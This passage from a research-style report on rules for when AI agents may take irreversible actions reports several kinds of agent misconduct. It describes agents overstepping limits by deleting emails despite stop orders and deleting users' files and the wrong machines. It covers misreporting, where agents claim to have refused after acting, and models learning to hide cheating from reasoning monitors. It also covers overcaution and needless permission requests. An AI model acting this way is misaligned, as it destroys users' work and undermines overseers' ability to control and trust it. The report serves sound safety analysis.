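The bound also includes C, the probability of a common cause that defeats both, such as a mistake in the requirements. In the paper's example, p_A is 0.1%, p_B is 1% and C is 0.001%. The bound is p_A × p_B + C, which is 0.001% + 0.001%, or one in 50,000. Lowering p_A and p_B to 0.01% each would cut their product to one in 100 million, but C would keep the total just above one in 100,000.

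A flight in February 2005 shows how a common cause can defeat a separate safeguard. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could no longer send its commands. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the warning system blocked its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged what counted as a healthy fuel computer, and this one mistake disabled both the fuel transfer and the warning.

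Littlewood and Rushby concede that nobody has much experience in judging the probability of perfection. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the record of earlier, similar systems. An assessor's beliefs about the two components can also depend on each other. If the main system fails a test, for example, the assessor may start to doubt that the developers understood the requirements for either component. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses this problem.

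The same structure suits an agent whose deletion tool has a simple guard that refuses to delete any volume in use. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful deletion once in 1,000 tasks, and engineers who have proved the guard correct give it a 1% chance of being flawed. Multiplying the two gives a bound of one harmful deletion in 100,000 tasks. But if the agent and the guard both rely on an inventory that is wrong in one task in 1,000, the bound rises to about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the inventory.

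A guard that misses 1% of harmful deletions has a 63% chance of missing at least one in 100 independent attempts. A guard with a 1% chance of having any flaw is much safer, because its chance of ever missing a harmful deletion is at most 1%, however many the agent attempts, as long as the conditions it was built for still hold.

### Severity rules for agents

Several proposals from 2026 apply this kind of scale to agents. Armesto and Kolb set a minimum probability that four conditions all hold: the agent has understood the task, its evidence is admissible, its method is allowed, and someone with authority permits the action. This minimum depends on the action's severity and may never fall as severity rises, but they don't say how fast it should rise. Setting it at 1 − c/L, where L is the loss if the action causes harm, would cap the expected loss at c, if meeting all four conditions makes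 an action harmless.

Ghanem uses a table instead of a formula. It weighs five properties of an action:

- how much harm a mistake would do
- how quickly someone could reverse it
- whether there is time for a person to review it
- whether an independent check exists
- whether an attacker could influence it

Reversibility matters most, because undoing an error limits the harm it does. Together with the other factors, it determines whether the agent may act alone, within limits set by a person, or only after approval, or may only give advice.

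The table below applies both approaches to three actions. The losses are invented and measured in minutes of a person's time. Answering a question takes one minute, and a million minutes is about eight years of one person's work.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Highest acceptable risk | Clean trials needed | Result under Ghanem's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft that has a version history | 10 | 10% | About 30 | Act within set limits |
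| Email a client | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | Ask for approval |
| Delete a production volume | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 3 million | Ask for approval |

The draft is easy to restore, but no independent check can establish that an edit is an improvement, so the agent doesn't get complete freedom to edit it. If the email answers a message from outside, an attacker may have shaped the reply, so without an independent check the agent should only prepare the email for a person to send. Deleting the volume also needs an independent check, such as a query for services that use it. Without one, a person should decide whether to delete the volume and carry out the deletion.

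Ghanem's criteria put the email and the deletion at the same level, although the acceptable risk for the deletion is only a thousandth of that for the email. Approval alone can't reduce the risk enough. If the agent proposes a harmful deletion once in 1,000 tasks and a reviewer catches 89% of them, as Anthropic's classifier did in the company's own study, the remaining risk is 110 times the limit of one in a million. Adding the guard, which has a 1% chance of being flawed, lowers the risk to 1.1 in a million, before counting causes that could make both the reviewer and the guard fail. The table helps the designer decide who should be involved, but the designer still has to work out whether their involvement lowers the risk enough.

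Ghanem's framework is a conceptual proposal for software security, without experiments, and it leaves whoever is responsible for the system to define "high" and "low". It is also inconsistent about irreversible actions. Its definition of acting within set limits covers only reversible actions, but its rule for assigning levels also accepts a good independent check in place of reversibility when there is no time for review.

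### When doing nothing is irreversible

A strict rule for irreversible actions can do harm if it treats inaction as safe. An attacker may be copying customer records while the agent waits for approval to disconnect a server, and nobody can make those records secret again.

The threshold rule can include this loss. Suppose doing nothing would lose W on average. Acting is then better than doing nothing when:

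p > (L − W) / (B + L)

With B = 10 and L = 1,000, the cutoff is 0.990 if doing nothing loses nothing, but falls to 0.495 if doing nothing loses 500. Waiting for an answer can also do damage, and c should include it. If asking loses 50 instead of 1, the agent should act without asking when the probability is above 0.95 instead of 0.999.

Tang and colleagues treat silence as one of the agent's options, whose value includes the chance to step in later. Similarly, when an aircraft design relies on the pilots to respond to a failure, the FAA wants the analysis to cover what happens if they respond late or not at all.

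An assessment of a safeguard should include the losses from its own mistakes. Littlewood and Rushby add the expected loss from needless reactor shutdowns to the expected loss from missed emergencies, because a second system that can shut down the reactor can also do so by mistake. Suppose a guard stops one harmful deletion in every 1,000 tasks, and each deletion would have caused a loss of 10,000 units. The guard prevents an average loss of 10 units per task. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of tasks, at a loss of 20 units each, those mistakes lose only 0.2 units per task on average. But if the blocked tasks are urgent repairs worth 2,000 units each, the mistakes lose 20 units per task, and the guard does more harm than good.

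For emergencies, Ghanem recommends that a person decide in advance what the agent may do at machine speed, such as blocking a suspicious address for a limited time. The agent is not allowed to act outside those limits, even when the action can't wait. Inaction may sometimes do more harm than acting, but an attacker who can influence what the agent reads can also invent an emergency. The agent therefore needs evidence for the urgency as well as for the action. When the evidence is weak, it should prefer the emergency measure that is easiest to reverse, such as disconnecting the server instead of wiping it.

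### Harmful plans made of harmless steps

A rule that scores each action separately can miss a plan that causes damage in small steps. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a company that lets someone draft and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted. They conclude that a rule also needs limits on whole sequences of actions, including their total risk.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's actions by whether they are reversible, whether they affect other people, and whether they give anyone new access. The highest level is for sequences of two or more consequential actions of increasing severity, such as copying data out and then deleting the original. A thousand equally small deletions wouldn't qualify, because their severity doesn't increase.

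*The Controllability Trap* (2026), which is about military agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each tool call gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent must stop and ask for new authorization when the running total reaches a set limit. It must also show its planned steps and their projected scores so that a person can intervene earlier.

The scores have to reflect the current state of the system. Suppose a company has five copies of its data, deleting a copy scores 0.1, and the limit is 1. An agent that deletes all five copies reaches only 0.5, although the last deletion destroys the data for good. Deleting the last copy should score 1. The total also has to cover every agent that works on the same data, since otherwise five agents could delete one copy each.

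### Mistakes about what is reversible

All these rules depend on sorting actions correctly, and the agent may be the wrong one to do it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by reversibility and possible damage, and calls accurate sorting critical. The gate blocks safe actions if the categories are too coarse, and the categories become hard to maintain if they are too fine.

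Even rare mistakes matter when the loss is large. In the earlier example, a 1% chance that the undo fails raised the average loss from 2 to about 1,002. A 1% chance that the agent has wrongly classed a permanent deletion as reversible has the same effect. The agent's evidence that it can undo an action therefore has to be nearly as strong as the evidence it would need to take an irreversible one.

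An agent's own account of its actions is poor evidence, even after it has acted. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents recognize when they shouldn't act, found cases in which an agent took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

A safer design has the harness classify actions, using facts the agent can't alter. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed system for scientific computing that does this by file location. Its agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need confirmation to write anywhere else in the home directory. One reason is that some of those other files control the agent's permissions. An edit to one of them is easy to undo, but before anyone does, the agent could use its new permissions to do something permanent.

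### Making the action reversible instead

Making an action reversible often takes less work than proving it safe. In the table above, the agent needed three million clean trials before it could delete a production volume on its own. Suppose the tool first saves a snapshot to separate storage. Restoring the snapshot loses 100 units, and the restore fails once in 10,000 times. The average loss from a wrong deletion then falls from 1,000,000 units to about 200. The acceptable risk rises to 0.5%, and about 600 clean trials are enough to show that the agent stays within it.

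The company also has to show that the restore is that reliable, which takes about 30,000 successful test restores. That is about a hundredth of the original number of trials, and engineers can run the tests safely on copies. The snapshot must be stored where the deletion can't reach it, or the average loss goes back to a million.

Replit took this approach after its agent deleted data in 2025, Ghanem notes, by automatically separating development from production data and improving rollback. Under Ghanem's criteria, a tested automatic restore could also allow an agent to delete a volume within set limits instead of needing approval each time, as long as an independent check exists and attackers can't influence which volume is chosen.

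When an action can't be undone, the agent can sometimes take a smaller step and leave the permanent one to a person. Armesto and Kolb suggest drafting a message without sending it, or reserving a fare without buying the ticket. This gives the person something exact to approve, but it doesn't reduce the number of approvals.

For frequent deletions, a proof about the deletion tool may still be the better choice, because each snapshot takes up storage. If a customer asks a company to erase personal data for good, keeping a snapshot would defeat the purpose, so the agent needs strong evidence beforehand that it has found the right records.

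## Training an agent to keep the rule

After choosing a licensing rule, the designer still has to get the agent to follow it. The designer can write the rule into the agent's instructions, train the model to follow it, or enforce it with a gate outside the model, such as the reviewing agent that Trębacz and colleagues describe. Instructions are quick to write and change, but the agent can lose or ignore them. Training makes the behavior part of the model, but the model learns whatever earned the reward, which may not be what the designer wanted.

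### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her account, which Willison reproduces, she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting email anyway. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, and twice told it to stop. It kept issuing commands, including one it labeled a "nuclear option", which would trash everything older than 15 February except messages on a list to keep.

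Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped it by killing all the processes there. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness compresses the earlier part of a session that reaches the limit. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the compressed version left out her instruction. The same approach had worked well on a small test inbox, but a test that never triggers compaction can't show whether an instruction survives it. Compaction doesn't explain why her later messages had no effect, since she sent them while the deletions were under way.

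A harness could copy standing instructions verbatim into the context after every compaction. The model might still fail to follow them, as the PocketOS agent did with its written rule against destructive commands. A gate that held every deletion until Yue replied would have worked whether or not her instruction was still in the model's context.

### How a reward sets a cutoff

Training can teach an agent a cutoff without ever mentioning a probability. Suppose the agent gets a reward of +1 if it acts and is right, −λ if it acts and is wrong, and 0 if it abstains. Among situations that look the same to the agent, acting is right in a share p of them. The average reward for acting is then p − λ(1 − p). This is the threshold rule with B = 1 and L = λ, so acting is worthwhile when:

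p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 9, the cutoff is 0.9. Training makes the agent more likely to act above the cutoff and to abstain below it. If the designer gives a wrong action the same reward as abstaining, λ and the cutoff are both 0, so the best policy is to act on any guess.

A reward can likewise teach an agent to ask. If a reliable reviewer answers and asking a question loses the agent c, it should act alone only when p is above 1 − c/λ. With λ = 9, that cutoff is 0.95 for c = 0.45 and 0.99 for c = 0.09. If the designer forgets to penalize questions, c is 0 and the agent does best by asking whenever it is less than certain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a family of models released in July, includes a test for this fault, in which agents avoid a task by asking for permission they don't need.

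It is hard to train an agent to follow a high cutoff. Suppose λ is 999 and an action is harmless 99.8% of the time. The cutoff is 0.999, so the agent should abstain. Acting would lose 1 on average, but there is an 82% chance that 100 attempts do no harm, in which case the agent sees only rewards for acting. The designer can stage harmful cases to make them more common in training, but the agent then learns from the staged frequencies and may ask too often in ordinary work, where harm is rarer.

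The reward also depends on what the grader notices. Suppose the grader catches only a share d of wrong actions and rewards the rest as if they were right. The agent loses λ with probability (1 − p)d and otherwise gains 1, so acting is worthwhile when:

p > 1 − 1 / [d(1 + λ)]

With λ = 9, a perfect grader gives the intended cutoff of 0.9. A grader that catches half of the wrong actions lowers the cutoff to 0.8, and one that catches a tenth lowers it to 0, so the agent learns to act every time. The designer could raise λ to compensate, but would need to know d, the share of wrong actions the grader catches. An agent can lower d if it can make its mistakes harder to notice.

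### OpenAI's training against destructive actions

OpenAI has used rewards to make its coding agents less destructive. It had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. A request to "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can then lead to a command that deletes the user's work.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training that included a simulated user who made conflicting edits during the task. The model earned a reward if it finished without reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program for the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

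OpenAI had already used the simulated user for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and created a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. The table combines scores from that model's system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the GPT-5.6 card. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Score for avoiding destructive actions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
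| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (0.88 in the GPT-5.6 card) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 |

The scores don't isolate the effect of the reward. The first model trained with the simulated user scored only 0.05 higher than GPT-5.1-Codex. The largest increase came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also added the instructions about conflicts. Up to GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested and deployed its models with extra prompts that urged caution. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting data even when those prompts were absent, and even Sol, the largest of the three, scored below GPT-5.5. In *GPT-5.6*, a newsletter review of the system card, Zvi called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards" but welcomed the attempt to build the protection into the model.

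An agent could get a perfect avoidance score by never changing anything. For GPT-5.5 and its successors, OpenAI therefore reports a second score that also requires the model to complete the task. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44 on it, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. If the scores are shares of runs, Sol left the user's data alone in 83% of runs and completed the task in about half of those. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so scores in everyday use are probably higher.

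The training also seems to have carried over poorly to a harder, related task, in which the agent had to undo its own changes after a long session without touching the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88 on the ordinary test, scored 0.08 here for preserving the user's work and 0.01 for undoing exactly the right changes. Rewarding the model for leaving a user's edits alone apparently hadn't taught it to work out which changes were its own. After OpenAI trained its models on this task too, GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 and 0.52.

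For some actions, OpenAI puts a policy in the system message, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, and trains the model to obey whatever policy it finds there. The policy lists which actions need the user's confirmation. OpenAI can change it without retraining the model, and developers who build on the model can write their own. Sol scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions, 0.99 on high-stakes communications and 0.93 on general confirmations. These are good scores, but if the first is typical of real use, about one payment in 50 would still break the rule, so a company would have reason to put a gate on payments as well.

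### GPT-5.6 deletes users' files

The GPT-5.6 system card warned that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. OpenAI had each model continue recorded coding sessions from its staff, using simulated tools, and a monitor graded the results. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI said such actions remained rare but advised users to supervise the model in long coding sessions.

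According to the card, the model tended to assume that it could do anything the user hadn't "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". Under a licensing rule, the agent instead needs evidence before it acts. OpenAI suspected that the model's greater persistence was partly to blame, and had seen stronger effects when the instructions told the model to keep going.

In one case from inside OpenAI, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a server). Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone. The user had approved the operation, but not on those machines. The PocketOS agent made a similar mistake when it deleted the wrong volume.

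In July, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Matt Shumer posted that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. A report listed in the AI Incident Database quotes his post. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* notes that he had given the model full access to the computer. Three days after Shumer's post, Bruno Lemos reported another deletion. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* says that two developers' files were irreversibly deleted.

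Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". In the explanation that Willison (2026) quotes, the deletions mostly happened when three things came together:

- The user had enabled full access, with neither a sandbox nor the reviewing agent.
- The model tried to change $HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, so that it would point to a temporary folder.
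- The model then deleted $HOME by mistake.

If a deletion command meant for the temporary folder runs before the setting change takes effect, it erases the user's own files.

The system card had warned of destructive actions, but this mistake is different from ignoring the limits of a request. An agent that believes it is deleting its own temporary folder will consider the deletion harmless, so neither a well-trained cutoff of 0.999 nor a reward for preserving edits it has noticed would stop it. Checking which folder $HOME refers to at that moment would catch the mistake, however confident the agent is.

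OpenAI first changed the instructions and the software around the model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux as saying that OpenAI was updating the developer message, steering users toward safer permission modes, and adding safeguards to the harness. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), relying on reporting by The Decoder, says that by 20 August Codex was checking the target of each deletion command before running it, and OpenAI had removed a way for users to turn on full access by accident. An unsigned summary, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system settings such as $HOME and also gave the model further safety training.

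### Penalties that teach concealment

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, and a monitor can often spot a bad plan there. Penalizing the model whenever its reasoning mentions such a plan gives it an incentive to carry out the plan without mentioning it. Suppose a shortcut, such as faking a test result, earns a reward of 1, and the monitor subtracts 2 if the reasoning mentions it. The model then scores −1 if it takes the shortcut and mentions it, 0 if it doesn't take the shortcut, and 1 if it takes the shortcut without mentioning it.

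In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalized a model when its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating on coding tasks. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating at a high rate. Anyone who judged the training by the reasoning alone would have seen an improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

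The same pressure would make a licensing rule harder to enforce. An agent penalized for writing "I haven't checked whether production uses this volume" might learn to check, or it might just learn to leave out the sentence. If it just leaves out the sentence, it still deletes the volume on the same weak evidence, and an approver who reads its reasoning is less likely to notice.

In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the model's reasoning detected misbehavior substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. In the test of destructive actions, the monitors that read reasoning did better with Sol than with GPT-5.5, because Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly. But a monitor can't learn everything from written reasoning. When its tools were unavailable, Sol sometimes planned in its reasoning to be open about the problem, yet presented unverified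 work as finished in its final answer.

OpenAI also measures whether models can control their reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are low, which suggests that models can't easily hide their thinking on request. But Baker and colleagues found that training can make a model less open even when no one asks it to be.

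It is safer to base the reward on what the agent did. With OpenAI's simulated user, for example, a program can compare the files before and after the task to see whether the user's edits survived, whatever the agent wrote about them. The designer can then leave the reasoning out of the reward and use it only to look for problems. Some pressure toward concealment may remain, because a company that repeatedly discards models whose reasoning looks bad will tend to keep models that hide bad reasoning, along with those that behave well.

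## Testing whether an agent keeps the rule

An agent can sound careful in its reasoning and still break the rule, so a test has to score the agent's actions. The test also has to include cases where acting is right, or an agent could score well by doing nothing.

### Four things to count

A test should count harmful actions taken, harmless actions blocked, needless questions and tasks finished. Suppose it has 100 tasks, each of which depends on one action. The action is harmless in 80 tasks and harmful in the other 20. The agent could find out which by running a read-only query, so any question it asks the reviewer is needless. The reviewer always answers correctly.

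| Agent | Harmful actions taken (of 20) | Harmless actions blocked (of 80) | Needless questions | Tasks finished (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Always acts | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Checks first, with a few mistakes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 77 |

The agent that always refuses gets a perfect score if testers count only harmful actions. Testers can combine the columns by using the losses from the threshold rule. If a blocked action loses 10 and a question loses 1, refusing everything loses 800 and always asking loses 100. The agent that checks first loses 35 plus the damage from its one harmful action, so it does better than always asking only if that damage is below 65. Testers seldom know how much damage a mistake would do in someone else's company, so they should publish the four counts separately. They can measure false blocks most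 directly by pairing each harmful task with a closely matched harmless one, as the test of Caper did.

### Going beyond what the user authorized

Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, 2026) built a benchmark from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its user's instructions. For each case they recorded the instruction, what counts as finishing the task, and which actions the user had not authorized. In one task, a user asks for help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. An agent that posts the user's code there may find the right fix, but the user did not authorize it to post.

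Varying the setting, the consequences and the pressure on the agent turned the 44 cases into 286 tasks. There are 14 kinds of pressure. Some are ordinary, such as a vague instruction, an expired one that still seems to apply, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Two come from attackers, such as a forged approval. The sandbox doesn't block the unauthorized action, but the agent can always finish the task without it. A simulated user answers if the agent asks, but doesn't otherwise intervene.

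Four models attempted every task once at each of two levels of reasoning effort in each of three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs, and the rate for individual models ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%. The lowest rate for any combination was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness. The harness affected the rate for some models. Sol took an unauthorized action in 13.5% of its runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

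About 92% of runs finished the task, but only about 75% did so without overstepping. More reasoning didn't help overall, as the overstepping rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%), so a test that used only attacks would miss much of the problem.

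The 19.2% includes unauthorized actions that do no damage, so it is not a rate of harm. The paper opens with a case much like that of Summer Yue's inbox, in which a user asks which emails could be deleted and the agent deletes some without waiting for approval. The emails turn out to be promotions, but a test of a licensing rule should still count the deletion as a failure, since the agent had no better grounds for it than if they had been important.

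Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference persisted after adjustment for the model, harness, effort and type of task. Asking may not have prevented the violations, though, because agents may ask more readily when the boundary is easy to notice. The simulated user also never tired of questions, unlike the human reviewers described earlier, and the benchmark doesn't measure which questions were unnecessary.

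### Drift over many steps

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents gradually exceed their authority when no attacker is involved. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email may already have the contact record it needs but also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Each of the 648 tasks can be completed with permitted actions but also offers a tempting shortcut. The instructions don't forbid the shortcut outright, so the agent has to infer from context and professional norms that it is off limits.

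In one part of the study, eight models each had up to four attempts at every task, for a total of about 20,000 runs. For 86% of tasks, at least one of the up to 32 runs finished within bounds, so staying within them was usually possible. On an average task, though, only 34% of runs did so. Of the 89 tasks that no run finished within bounds, 54 were never finished at all, and 35 were finished only by crossing the boundary.

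The full study covered 13 models and 25,207 runs. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Finished the task | Crossed the boundary | Finished within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

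Llama-4-Maverick looks safest by boundary crossings alone, but it finished barely a quarter of its tasks. Ministral-3-14B finished the most tasks without crossing the boundary, although the three Llama models in the study crossed it less often and six other models finished more than 90% of their tasks.

A more elaborate harness, in which the agent plans first and then carries out the plan, mostly made Qwen3.6-35B less capable. It cut the agent's crossings from 61% to 8%, but among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that finished the task fell from 94% to 23%.

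Across the 13 models, those that finished more tasks also tended to cross the boundary more often, probably partly because an agent that does little has few chances to overstep. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between the two among their 24 combinations, most of which finished nearly all their tasks. In Cao and colleagues' study, even models with almost equal completion rates differed by up to 17 points in how often they crossed the boundary, so finishing a task doesn't require crossing it.

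When one of the three most drift-prone models crossed the boundary on a task at least once, it did so in about 85% of its attempts at that task, so running the agent again is a poor remedy. The most common fault was collecting too much data, usually in the first half of a run. Agents tended to exceed the scope of the task later. A limit on early searches would address the first fault, and a check on whether the task is already finished would address the second.

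These rates don't estimate how often agents drift in ordinary work, because the automatic check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs crossed the boundary. Persistent failures went to human review. Qwen3.6-35B was one of the two models used in those trials, so it may rank first partly because its own runs helped select the tasks. A human audit of 20 tasks found a workable permitted route in only 14.

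### Failing to look and going ahead anyway

An agent can break a rule because it never checked whether an action was allowed, or because it checked and went ahead anyway. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) distinguishes the two in simulated airline customer service. Three agents running open-weight models handled requests such as cancellations. In some runs, the system showed them whether the policy allowed the action, and they went against that decision in one of 95 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Most violations happened because the agent hadn't checked. One model, gpt-oss, had never read the booking in two thirds of its forbidden cancellations.

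A second experiment supports this explanation. Fayyazi and colleagues placed the agents at 99 points where another agent had broken the policy. Without a ruling on the action, gpt-oss committed the violation in 40% of cases, Gemma-4 in 15% and Qwen3.8 in 6%. When the history also contained a query about the action and the answer that it was not allowed, the three models together committed the violation once in 297 cases. For this kind of failure, a harness that forces the agent to make that query should help more than a more strongly worded instruction.

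However, an agent that knows the relevant fact may still break the rule. In the researchers' own benchmark, a single fact, such as a note that an access token belongs to a colleague, decides whether an action is authorized. After reading that fact, the four models tested still took the forbidden action in 2% to 13% of runs. A plausible reason for the higher rate is that these agents had to infer that the fact ruled out the action, whereas the airline system gave agents the verdict.

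Some agents in this benchmark acted first and then asked for permission as if the action were still pending. If the request was denied, an agent might report that it had been unable to proceed, even though it had already acted. A test that only counts questions would rate these agents as cautious. Testers should therefore use the system's log, not the agent's report, to establish the order of events.

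The evidence on frontier models comes from published runs on airline customer-service tasks by four older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. The agents made 227 forbidden changes and 667 allowed ones. They told the customer something false that made the change look permitted before 26% of the forbidden changes and before none of the allowed ones. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that a booking made on 12 May was within 24 hours of 15 May, then cancelled it with a full refund.

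This is another kind of failure, and a forced lookup wouldn't fix it, because the agent had read the booking and still misapplied the rule. But it doesn't show that the agents knew they were breaking the policy. An honest mistake about the rule would also produce a false statement followed by a forbidden change, and an allowed change needs no false statement to justify it. Claude gave both dates openly, which looks more like bad reasoning than concealment.

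### Answering when the right response is to abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, along with others that do. A typical unanswerable question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact.

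Letting one of these models reason for longer made its answers more accurate but didn't make it better at abstaining, and on one set of problems made it worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this is because training rewards definite answers. That fits the previous section's calculation that an agent that loses nothing by being wrong does best to guess. An instruction describing when to abstain did help.

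Newer results show a similar weakness in small reasoning models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that these models abstained less reliably than both people and versions without reasoning training. The models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. A reward that penalized reasoning past that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average, so the weakness comes at least partly from training.

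Current large models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Removing the right answer raised the rates by only 5 points on average, so abstention depended far more on a model's general tendency to abstain than on whether the right answer was available. Some of the abstentions may still have been sensible, since a model may be unable to identify the right answer even when it is listed.

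*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out, such as fetching an object that isn't there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of them. Better prompting raised another model's abstention rate from 16.5% to 93.6%. But because every instruction in the set calls for abstention, a robot that refused everything would score 100%, and the results don't show how many good instructions the improved model would refuse.

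### From test scores to real work

An agent may behave differently if it recognizes a test. In *Trilemma* (2026), 90 of 350 agents in a simulated workplace treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that such an agent might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because its actions have no real consequences. In earlier experiments summarized in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and direction of the effect varied between models, so no single correction will turn test scores into rates in real use.

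Graders make mistakes too. The model that graded abstention for Kirichenko and colleagues was right 88% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' grader agreed with a person on 97 of 100 runs about whether the agent had overstepped. That level of agreement is good enough when a fifth of runs contain a violation, but not when violations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs contain a violation, a grader that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 3% of the rest will report about 40 violations, and about 30 of them will be false.

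The person and the grader sometimes disagree about the rule itself. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a user asked the AI agent to send a booking agent some performance dates, and the AI agent also sent the venues and ticket tiers. The person counted this as overstepping, but the grader didn't. Both authorization benchmarks also check only for violations their designers listed in advance, so they miss unanticipated ones.

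The best evidence on how well tests predict a model's behavior in real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and compared its rate of misbehavior with the rate after release. Predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When the frequency of a type of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change in 92% of comparable cases, while tests built from difficult prompts did so in 54%. The models also identified these conversations as tests far less often than they did traditional tests.

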